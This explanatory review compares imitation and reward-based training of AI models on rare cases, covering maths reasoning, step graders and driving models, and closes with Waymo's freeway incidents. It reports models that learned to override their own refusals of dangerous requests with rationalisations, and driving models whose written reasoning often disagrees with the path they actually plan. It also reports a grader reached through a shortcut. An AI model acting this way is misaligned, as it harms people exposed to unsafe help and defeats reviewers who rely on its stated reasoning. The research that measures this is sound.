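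That dismal result does not show that the model had learned only the form of the search. Liu and colleagues blame small errors that compounded in the unfamiliar scenes, and the model's lack of memory. A robot that cannot remember which drawers it has opened would struggle to search systematically even in a familiar kitchen.

General-purpose models that kept a record of the whole attempt did better without fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 23.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 23.2%. To find out why they failed so often, the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and two other models on individual skills, such as turning a cube or opening a named container, and told them whatever they would normally have had to discover. The three models succeeded in 72% to 81% of these tests.

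In the full tasks, failed movements accounted for about a fifth of the three models' failures. Between 64% and 72% occurred because the model never gathered evidence or made a wrong decision about evidence it had. Often the model never opened the drawer or lifted the cover hiding an object, although the hiding place had typically been in view at least five times.

One of the ten tasks was to open a box whose sliding bolts block one another. When the bolts were visible, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each succeeded 94.4% of the time. When a cover hid them, so that the robot had to work out the order by trial and error, GPT-6 Astra did just as well, but Opus 5.5's success rate fell to 36.8%. In about half of its failed attempts, it pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

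## Copying steps, grading steps and rewarding results

Kong and colleagues' models handled new combinations of steps much better once they had practised for a reward as well as copying worked solutions. Results like these fit a common belief that models memorise what they copy and generalise from what earns them a reward, but two replies from 2026 suggest that the choice of examples matters at least as much as the training method. If the belief were true, developers could improve a model's handling of unfamiliar cases by changing the training method, without collecting more material from experts.

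### What the two objectives favour

Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model gives the complete solution *y* to problem *x*. Fine-tuning on expert solutions maximises

$$J_{\text{copy}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{expert}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the earlier fine-tuning objective with the sign reversed and all the words of a solution taken together. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the goal of reinforcement learning as

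$$J_{\text{reward}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reward *r* is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other term is a penalty for moving far from π_ref, the model as it was before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The solutions in the first formula come from the expert, so they can contain steps that the model would never have tried. The solutions in the second come from the model, so reward can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. However, any route to a correct answer receives the reward, including routes that no expert demonstrated.

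GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, has the model make several attempts at each problem and scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. If a model gets some kind of case right once in a hundred attempts, its chance of at least one success in eight is only 7.7%. Both objectives are also averages over the training problems, so a kind of case missing from those problems adds nothing to either.

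In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) survey fine-tuning methods that give each word its own weight. Some learn only from the words that the model predicts worst, others only from words it already considers likely. An expert's departure from routine is almost by definition improbable, so methods that learn only from likely words could discard the words that carry her judgement. Methods that learn from the worst-predicted words would keep them, but would also keep her typing errors. Yu and colleagues point out that probability alone is a poor guide to whether an unexpected word is a hard step or noise.

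### New rules for a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave the dispute its slogan with the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. They trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on two tasks. In the card game, the model sees four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. It chose compass directions in training and turns such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The instructions stated which rule applied.

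Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The navigation figures give the share of individual steps that were correct:

| Task with the changed rule | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
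| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Further fine-tuning made the models worse on every test. The pattern was the same when only appearances changed. After training on black cards, success on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning, the better method, still failed on 85% of hands in the card game, so "generalizes" overstates the result. It also depended on the fine-tuning that came before it. Without any fine-tuning, every run failed because the original model rambled and the checker could not find an answer to reward. When there was too much, the model kept to the training rule even after reinforcement learning. The benefit came largely from feedback during the task, when a program checked each answer and the model could revise it.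 The improvement under the new rule was 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten, but a doctor's adviser seldom gets ten corrections before the patient acts.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast when tasks grew longer. Their agents searched Wikipedia to answer several questions at once. One agent learned from rewards on tasks with two questions. The other copied successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks with one, two and three questions. On tasks with six questions, the rewarded agent averaged 1.63 correct answers and the copying agent 0.09. With sixteen questions, the averages were 1.90 and zero.

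The scoring may exaggerate this collapse. A response earned nothing if the number of answers differed from the number of questions, so an agent that had learned to stop after three answers would get no credit for any of them. Zhao and colleagues saw that kind of rigidity about length in their letter puzzles.

### Longer training on better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped fine-tuning too soon and used poor examples. They had a language model write long reasoning traces for about 20,000 maths problems and kept only the traces with correct answers. After one pass of fine-tuning on these traces, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, was much better at maths but little better at other subjects, and worse at following instructions, which matched the earlier findings.

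The researchers then made eight passes over the training data. On several tests outside maths, scores fell at first, then rose above their starting level. During the dip, the model's responses grew much longer and included a lot of fruitless exploration. They shortened again as accuracy recovered. Someone who tested the model only during the dip could have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning does not generalise.

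Repetition helped more than variety. With the same number of training updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave a coding score of 51.7%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 45.4%. But a smaller set is more likely to miss rare cases. If a kind of case comes up once in 10,000 problems, a set of 2,500 has a 78% chance of containing none, compared with 14% for a set of 20,000. A developer who chose the smaller set for its better average score would leave out most kinds this rare.

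The examples mattered even more than the length of training:

| Training examples for Qwen3-14B | Coding | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Maths, long verified traces | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the exploratory reasoning | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same maths problems, human solutions from NuminaMath | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| A number game, long traces | 43.8% | 53.0% |

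The human solutions in NuminaMath, a public collection, are typically short, and some have missing steps. Copying them nearly halved the model's coding score. This looks like the harm one would expect from the gaps in surgeons' explanations, but the missing steps may not be the main cause, because the solutions also differ from the model's usual writing in style and quality. Brevity alone cannot be the main cause, because the verified solutions without exploratory reasoning were also short and did no harm.

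The number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, contains almost no knowledge useful for programming, but its traces are full of trial and error, checking and backtracking. Ren and colleagues think the model picked up these habits. If so, a developer who wants an expert's steps should also ask for the false starts, which experts usually delete when they write up a solution.

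Weaker models gained much less from the same traces. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved little or not at all on any test and kept producing long responses, apparently copying the length of the reasoning without its substance.

Habits that help on some tasks can also do harm on others. After training on the long traces, models complied with dangerous requests more often, and 67.3% of one model's responses to such requests contained a rationalisation such as "for educational purposes", up from 6.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist and treated its own refusal as another obstacle. Persisting would also be wrong when searching for iron trials that suit the woman with haemochromatosis.

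In their own comparison, with the same problems and number of updates, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests. They do not claim a general advantage, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings.

### Rare methods in the training data

Hou and colleagues also questioned the comparison because, in a typical experiment, reinforcement learning uses eight attempts at each problem while fine-tuning uses one correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and tested it on twelve tasks in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one solution per problem did about as well in maths but worse on the other tasks.

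The gap nearly closed once fine-tuning had as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It disappeared when the researchers added about 98,000 wrong attempts to match the total number of attempts. Copying wrong attempts can be useful because many contain sound intermediate steps.

Fine-tuning did best, and outperformed reinforcement learning, when 90% of the solutions came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from a larger model. This weakens the slogan, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because most of the examples in that mix came from a model trained with it.

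To find out what the extra solutions contributed, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods used in each one. It identified 138 methods, a few common and most rare. The researchers counted a dataset as covering a method if the method appeared in it at least 100 times, which is about once in 1,400 solutions in the largest dataset. Datasets with more solutions per problem covered more of the rarest fifth of methods. Models trained on these datasets used those rare methods more often on questions outside maths, and answered more questions correctly using them.

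More solutions also mean more practice with everything else, so this does not prove that the rare methods caused the gain. A theorem about a very small network makes the explanation more plausible. In the theorem, each question has *K* correct answers, reached by different methods, and one method dominates the expert solutions. Suppose a test problem can be solved by only one method. For large *K*, the fine-tuned network is almost always right if that method made up at least 1/log *K* of the training solutions, but right at most half the time if its share was 1/*K* or less. For *K* = 100, those shares are about 22% and 1%. After reinforcement learning, the network handles all the methods equally well.

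This theorem assumes conditions that favor reinforcement learning. The network already associates the clue for each method with the right answer, the clues all appear equally often in the training problems, and the reward accepts every correct answer. None of these conditions holds for a novel case that calls for a method the model doesn't know.

Collecting one worked solution per case from an expert will mostly record the routine method. A second expert, or the same expert asked for another way to solve the case, may supply a method that the model needs later on an unusual case.

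### Why success in another subject is not enough

A rare method still differs from a rare case. In the maths data, a common method would often have solved the same problem, so the model often did not need the rare one. For the woman with haemochromatosis, the common method leads to harmful advice, and the model has to detect this before it has any reason to look for another method.

Transfer between subjects does not test that ability, because a programming question is obviously different from the maths a model trained on, while the second woman looks almost exactly like the first. A model that learned to check each calculation in maths might also check every step of its literature search in medicine and still never ask about her iron stores.

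The changed card rule is closer to her situation, since the cards look familiar and the old response is wrong, but the instructions state the change. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested whether a model notices an exception that nobody has pointed out, so their results don't show which method would serve her better. Rewarding results is also harder in her case, because the damage from excess iron may take decades to appear.

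### Building a grader for steps

Grading each step avoids the wait, provided that somebody can recognise a good step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds of grader. An *outcome reward model* reads a complete solution and estimates the probability *p* that its final answer is correct. A *process reward model* gives a separate probability for each step *z*ₜ, based on the problem *x* and the steps before it:

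$$p_t = \text{PRM}(x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1};\, z_t)$$

Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that step-by-step training made little difference to how often models answered school arithmetic problems correctly. When no reward model was used, a model rewarded for correct final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to copy human solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of those from the first model contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of those from the second.

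A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built a much larger grader at OpenAI, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to harder maths problems, one step to a line. People then marked the steps in order as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and the grader, another version of GPT-4, learned to predict these labels. It scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities it gives for each step being correct. Given many solutions to each problem, it picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems and did clearly better than an outcome grader.

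Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to scale, since a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels. They also tested the graders on 234 questions from science and maths exams that came out after the model's original training data was collected. The questions were new to the model but of kinds that students practise every year. Given 100 solutions to each question, the step grader chose a correct one for 72.9% of the questions and the outcome grader for 63.8%, while a simple vote for the most common answer was right on 61.3%.

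### Whether step labels are necessary

Human step labels are expensive, and in principle a learner may not need them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider data that record the steps of each attempt but only its total reward. They fit a rule that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the rule whose totals best match the recorded ones. They then prove that the error in predicting how well a policy will perform is, with high probability and up to a constant factor, at most

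$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, *N* the number of recorded attempts, |ℛ| the number of candidate rules and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage, as the largest ratio of how often the policy takes some step in some situation to how often the data show that step there.

*C* depends on how often each single step appears in the data, not on how often the whole sequence does. Suppose a procedure has ten independent choices and a policy always makes a choice that the data show half the time. Each step then appears in half the attempts, so *C* is just 2, even though only one attempt in 1,024 matches the policy from start to finish. Learning from outcomes alone is therefore no harder statistically than learning from graded steps, up to factors that are powers of *H*. Those factors can still be large in practice.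 By this bound, a procedure twice as long needs eight times as much data for the same accuracy.

Rare steps make *C* large. If the right policy always orders a blood test in some unusual situation and the recorded experts did so in 1% of such situations, *C* is at least 100. If they never did, *C* is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Grading the steps in the same records would not help much, because steps missing from the records can't be graded.

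The theorem also does not supply a practical method, and early attempts to get step grades from outcomes worked poorly. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. If the model's confidence drops sharply after a step, the method labels that step an error. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) later tested this method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. It scored 45.3 out of 100 at locating the first mistake in a solution, even with 197,000 training examples.

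Fan and colleagues instead have a model write out its reasoning about a solution, grade every step, and finally judge whether the answer is correct. The model is rewarded only for that last judgement. Training on 3,200 examples raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2 on the same test, ahead of the much larger GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training. The gain depended on the written reasoning, since the same training raised a sister model's score by 13.9 points when it reasoned first but by 0.7 when it gave only labels.

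The explanation is that checking the steps helps the model judge the answer, so a reward for good judgements also strengthens careful checking. Fan and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much information about the steps the written reasoning must contain:

$$I_{\text{steps}} \;\ge\; H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{error}} - H_{\text{left}}$$

*H* with the label "before" is the model's uncertainty about the answer before it reasons, "error" is the uncertainty due to its wrong judgements, and "left" is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the correct grade of every step. Suppose the model starts with one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss, and its final judgements are wrong 5% of the time, which makes the error term 0.29 bits. In maths, sound steps nearly always lead to a right answer, so perhaps 0.1 bits are left and the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits about the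 steps. In medicine, a patient can get worse after faultless care, so more uncertainty is left. If 0.7 bits are left, the minimum falls to 0.01 bits.

The results outside maths fit this account. On tasks where agents used tools, the same method raised accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent often fails because it left out a necessary step, so a grader that looks for a bad step may find none. Even in maths, one model became better at judging answers while its step grades first improved and then got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut. Rewarding results can also change what a model's own steps mean, which is a separate danger for anyone who relies on reading them.

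### When a valid step looks wrong to the grader

Suppose a grader has seen only standard procedures and scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A single low probability then sharply reduces the whole score. A routine solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 0.82. If a valid solution has nine such steps and one unfamiliar step that the grader rates at 50%, it scores 0.42. That is lower than the 0.50 for a routine solution with nine steps at 98% and a real mistake that the grader rates at 60%.

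If a developer uses step scores only to choose among finished solutions, a low score on a good step can lose them one good answer. Using the scores as training rewards does more harm, because the model learns to avoid such steps altogether and loses any expert judgement it had.

Several labelling methods build in this bias. Annotators in Uesato and colleagues' study saw a reference solution while they looked for mistakes, which could make them suspicious of other routes. Lightman and colleagues showed their annotators only the correct final answer, to avoid favouring one route. Many automated methods have a model continue from each step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. These methods can mark an expert's step as wrong because the model cannot continue from it correctly. *AutoPSV* would have the same problem with a sound step unlike those its predictor was trained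 on.

There is little direct evidence on how graders treat valid but unusual steps, and the closest evidence concerns harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models typically fail to generalise beyond the two standard maths collections. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a grader trained on OpenAI's human labels fell from 68.2 on school arithmetic to 44.3 on olympiad-level problems, and one trained on automatic labels fell from 62.5 to 7.7. Their own grader, which reasons about each step before grading it, fell only from 89.5 to 80.0. It differs from the others in several ways, but reasoning first should help a grader accept a valid step it has never seen, as long as the reasoning is sound.

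The older work is also somewhat encouraging. The grader that Lightman and colleagues built regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the model solved in only a few attempts out of a hundred. A vote among the attempts would nearly always have rejected those solutions. But they were rare because the problems were hard, and they may have used ordinary methods.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) describes a more tolerant way to grade. A judge checks whether a solution contains a short list of assertions that any correct solution needs, in any wording. The solver can choose the steps in between. This works only if the assertions are necessary. If an expert includes "the adviser consulted at least one relevant trial" in the list, it rules out the right answer for the woman with haemochromatosis.

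Rules about the form of steps can also narrow a model's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues penalised their agent whenever it left out the markers around its notes, searches and answers. It learned faster but ended with 0.47 correct answers per two-question task, compared with 0.71 when it was rewarded only for its answers. They suspect that the penalty discouraged it from exploring better ways to reason. The agent could have used the markers and still given every answer it lost in this way.

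## Rare situations in automated driving

Automated driving applies the same training methods to an everyday task. Human drivers provide the demonstrations, almost all of which show routine driving. Developers also deliberately collect examples of rare events so that researchers can test models on road closures, accidents and construction sites.

### Learning to drive from recordings

A recorded drive pairs the camera images from each moment with the path the driver took next, so it can serve as a set of demonstrations without further labelling. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Qualcomm trained a typical model on such recordings. The model takes five front-camera images from the last half-second, the car's recent motion and its route, and predicts the car's position at every tenth of a second for the next five seconds. It learns by behaviour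 cloning, but imitates paths instead of text. Training reduces the average difference between the predicted path and the driver's path over all the moments in the recordings.

Most of those moments show a car moving at nearly constant speed. About 1.5% show hard braking, and about 2.8% show a car pulling away from a standstill. Both therefore have little effect on training and on the usual test score, which is the average distance between predicted and actual positions.

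Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its driver brakes to a stop at 3 metres per second squared. A model that starts to brake half a second late will stop five metres further on, perhaps beyond the stop line or after hitting another car. Its position is wrong by about 3.1 metres on average over the five predicted seconds. If it made this mistake in every hard-braking frame, its average error over all frames would rise by only about 5 centimetres, compared with an overall error of about 70 centimetres for the Qualcomm team's basic model.

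The team tried giving rare moments up to 15 times the normal weight in training when the recording showed that the driver was about to brake or accelerate hard. If every hard-braking frame had a weight of 15 and all others a weight of 1, hard braking's share of the total weight would rise from 1.5% to about 19%. They also trained the model to report the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line.

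With both changes, the model planned to overrun the stop line at a red light in 6.8% of cases, down from 7.3%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The researchers gave no margins of error, and the model never controlled a car, so these small differences are weak evidence.

### Explaining why the driver braked

A recording shows that a driver slowed down, but not why. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that learns to write a short explanation, called a *chain of causation*, before it plans a path. The labelling works as follows:

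1. Software selects clips in which the driver made a clear decision.
2. In each clip, the labellers mark a moment just before the decision, usually half a second before the driver starts to respond.
3. An annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and notes anything that could affect the decision, such as a pedestrian by the road.
4. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's first decision from a fixed list, with at most one choice about speed and one about steering.
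5. The annotator writes an explanation that links the decision to causes noted in step 3.

The order matters because annotators who have seen the whole clip may explain a decision by something the driver could not yet see. NVIDIA found such mistakes in earlier collections, along with vague advice to be cautious and irrelevant remarks about sunny weather. People check or write only about a tenth of the explanations, and large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 produce the rest by a similar procedure.

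The driver gives none of these reasons, so the explanations are an onlooker's reconstruction of the driver's judgement. The fixed list of 15 decisions does not include reversing, for example out of a blocked road. But some clips do cover situations in which the driver had to stay alert and ended up doing nothing, such as passing pedestrians who were waiting to cross. Video alone would not show these checks, just as the films of surgeons did not show checks that changed nothing.

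Alpamayo-R1 first learned to predict paths, using a collection of 80,000 hours of driving. NVIDIA then fine-tuned it on 700,000 clips with explanations. Let *o* be what the car observes, *e* the explanation and *a* the driver's path. Fine-tuning maximises the average of

$$\log \pi(e, a \mid o) = \log \pi(e \mid o) + \log \pi(a \mid e, o)$$

The last term measures how well the model predicts the path from the explanation and the observations together. If the observations alone are enough to predict the path, the model can do well on this term without using the explanation.

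NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. A large reasoning model scores each explanation from 0 to 5 against the labelled one. A program gives a further reward if the planned path matches the explanation in both speed and steering, and another reward discourages unsafe paths. NVIDIA tested these rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

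| Training | Average distance from human path | Explanation score | Agreement of explanation and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for explanations and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its explanations, the explanations became much better but matched the model's own plans less often. A developer who looked only at the explanations would have seen a clear improvement and missed the growing mismatch.

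#### Did the explanations improve the driving?

To measure the benefit of explanations, NVIDIA fine-tuned another model on the same clips without the explanations. Each model proposed six paths and was scored on the average error of the closest one. On hard cases, explanations reduced this error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 12%. On more ordinary cases, they reduced it by about 5%. Because a car can follow only one path, scoring the best of six understates the error of both models.

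A third model wrote short action labels, such as "gentle decelerate", without reasons. Its error on hard cases was 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain came from naming the action and the rest from explaining it.

In 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11% with explanations. The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but that difference is less than one scenario and is within the margins of error of two to three points. The average distance between close encounters that were the car's fault hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. The simulations therefore provide reasonable evidence that explanations helped the car stay on the road, but almost none that they helped it avoid other road users.

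### When the path does not follow the words

Rewarding a model for agreement between its reasoning and its actions is useful only if it may write one thing and do another. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, measured how often this happens in unusual situations. They recorded 1,000 nine-second scenes over two years, mainly around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg and Mannheim and in the Black Forest. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, includes road closures, accidents, construction sites, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres an hour. It also includes some ordinary intersections and night driving, which is rare in an older standard dataset but common on the road. Tens of thousands of hours of training data probably include many similar scenes.

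#### Two measures

An unusual scene often has several acceptable solutions, and the human driver showed only one. The researchers therefore compare a model's plan with three reference paths for each scene and score it from 0 to 10:

| Most similar reference path | Points |
|---|---|
| The expert's path | 10 |
| The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable path that ignores the instruction, such as a left turn instead of a right | 4 |
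| Driving off the road without a crash | 1 |
| Crash | 0 |

A plan that only partly matches one of the first three types earns that type's points multiplied by the similarity. For example, a plan that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed path earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 points. Plans that match no reference get 3.5, and jerky or winding plans lose up to two points. In simulated scenes, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with a rating from a full simulation, while distance from the expert's path had a weaker correlation of −0.45.

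The other measure is the share of a model's stated actions that match its planned path. Each model describes its steering and its change of speed for the first three seconds and for the last two, which makes four actions. A small language model sorts each description into a standard category, and a program works out the actual category from the planned path.

#### Better plans, poor agreement

Among models built for driving, the three best planners all wrote out reasoning. They were Alpamayo 2, with a score of 5.06, Alpamayo 1.5, with 4.69, and OneVL, with 3.91. Three models without reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52. AutoVLA also wrote out reasoning but scored 3.13, below two of the models without it.

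To see whether the stated actions were better than the planned paths, Wagner and colleagues used a simple mathematical model of a car to turn the stated actions into paths, and then scored those as well:

| Model | Scenes where all four actions matched | Stated actions better, when they differed | Score of model's own path | Score of stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 37.9% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
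| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 46.2% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 80.0% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 86.0% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 67.9% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 75.8% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 79.8% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 67.6% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 60.5% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 85.1% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

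The written reasoning and the plan disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. A scene counts as a disagreement if any of the four actions differs. Individual actions matched 50% to 77% of the time. Even at 77%, all four would match in only 35% of scenes if the matches were independent. The classifier probably caused little of the disagreement by misreading text, because it was about 99% accurate on reworded actions in English. The general-purpose models' reasoning and plans also disagreed when the models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

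For eight of the ten models, the stated actions led to better plans. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models have "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", the part that produces the path. This may not be literally true, because the researchers tuned their conversion of words into paths on expert driving from their own collection, while the models had no such tuning. Six of the eight also had no component built for planning paths and had to write out coordinates as text. Some of them often copied the car's past path instead, and the researchers then substituted a plan to drive straight on at constant speed, which is easy to beat when the road ahead is closed.

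The two Alpamayo models, the best planners, were the exceptions, as their own paths were usually better than their stated actions. The conversion may have lowered the scores of their stated actions, since even the expert's actions scored only 5.93 after being converted.

#### Removing and corrupting the reasoning

The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning affected the path. In the four driving models, they either hid the reasoning from the part that produces the path or stopped the model from generating it. Plan scores rose by 0.04 to 0.16 points for Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, and fell by 0.06 for OneVL. Most of these changes are close to the normal variation between runs.

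Researchers made the Alpamayo models' choice of words more and more random until the reasoning was nonsense. Agreement between the reasoning and the path fell sharply, but the quality of the plans fell much less. The decoder can probably get the information it needs directly from the camera images. In OneVL, the readable text is a by-product with no connection to the path.

The reasoning these models write while driving therefore can't be the main source of their better plans. The models may simply have better training data, or practice with explanations may have improved how they interpret a scene. Similarly, in the small mazes of Yang and colleagues, practice at predicting the search helped a network that did not use the prediction to choose its move.

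NVIDIA's reward raised agreement to 0.85 on the company's own recordings, but the later Alpamayo models matched only 56% to 61% of their stated actions on KITScenes. The models and measures differ, but it would be risky to assume that agreement learned on one set of roads carries over to unfamiliar scenes.

This is a serious problem for anyone who supervises a model by reading its steps, because the car may take a different path after a reviewer approves "slow down and steer left". Developers could let the stated action control the car, as in the test, so that the reviewer approves what the car actually does. Judging by these results, that would improve most of the models but make the two best worse.

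### Adding rare events to the training data

Drivers film plenty of animals on the road and strange construction sites, but usually with one dashboard camera, while driving models often need several synchronised views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates the missing views. It estimates the car's motion from the front video, then produces side and rear views that are consistent with one another.

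The researchers fine-tuned Alpamayo-R1 on different datasets and tested it in simulated rare events. The original model collided in 58.8% of them. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen drives lowered this to 11.1%, and adding rare events lowered it to zero, whether the side views were real or generated. Generated views are a promising substitute for expensive recordings, but most of the improvement came from the random drives.

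The final drop to zero is also less certain than it looks. The simulation covered 53 events, but the reported rates appear to be based on about 18, since 11.1% is two collisions in 18 events. If so, the rare-event data prevented two collisions, and zero collisions in 18 events is still compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

When the researchers added more rare data, in the form of generated views based on a Waymo collection, the model drove better around unusual vehicles, but its collision rate at complex intersections rose from zero to 12.5%. They point out that the Waymo recordings contain too few intersections where people direct traffic or cones mark the lanes. The system also can't generate a kind of event that nobody has filmed, because it only changes the views around a real event.

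*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added explanations to recordings of rare events. For 416,119 frames, people with driving experience marked as many as five things that should influence the driver and ranked them by importance. Language models then wrote what each marked thing implied and combined these points into a reason for the action. The marks record what an experienced driver would notice first, which written procedures often omit.

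Across eight models, training on these explanations reduced the average path error over five seconds by 7.84 metres. This average is not very informative, because the four models not built for driving started with errors of about 13 to 28 metres. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 are more useful. Its error fell from 3.49 to 2.94 metres, and its score on a scale based on human ratings rose from 6.66 to 7.81. The score rose only to 7.10 when the explanations did not point to objects in the image, so more than half of the gain came from pointing to objects.

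For the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, pointing added only 0.10 to a gain of 2.17. Training also included some rare situations more often, so the explanations may not account for all of either model's improvement.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, and its own analyses show that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These results are averages over a great deal of ordinary driving, so the taxis could still make repeated mistakes in an uncommon situation.

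According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared for freeway driving by testing its cars on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads to collect enough examples of rare events such as system failures and crashes. It also generated synthetic scenarios and varied its own car's behaviour, the actions of others and the conditions.

Even so, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction areas. Federal records list 13 cases, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026 to update its software (SFist, 2026). It also recalled more than 3,800 cars over the problem (ABC7 News, *10 freeway closure*).

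On 5 November, after freeway service had resumed, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

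The ban applies to driverless testing as well as passenger service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept its cars running on city streets.

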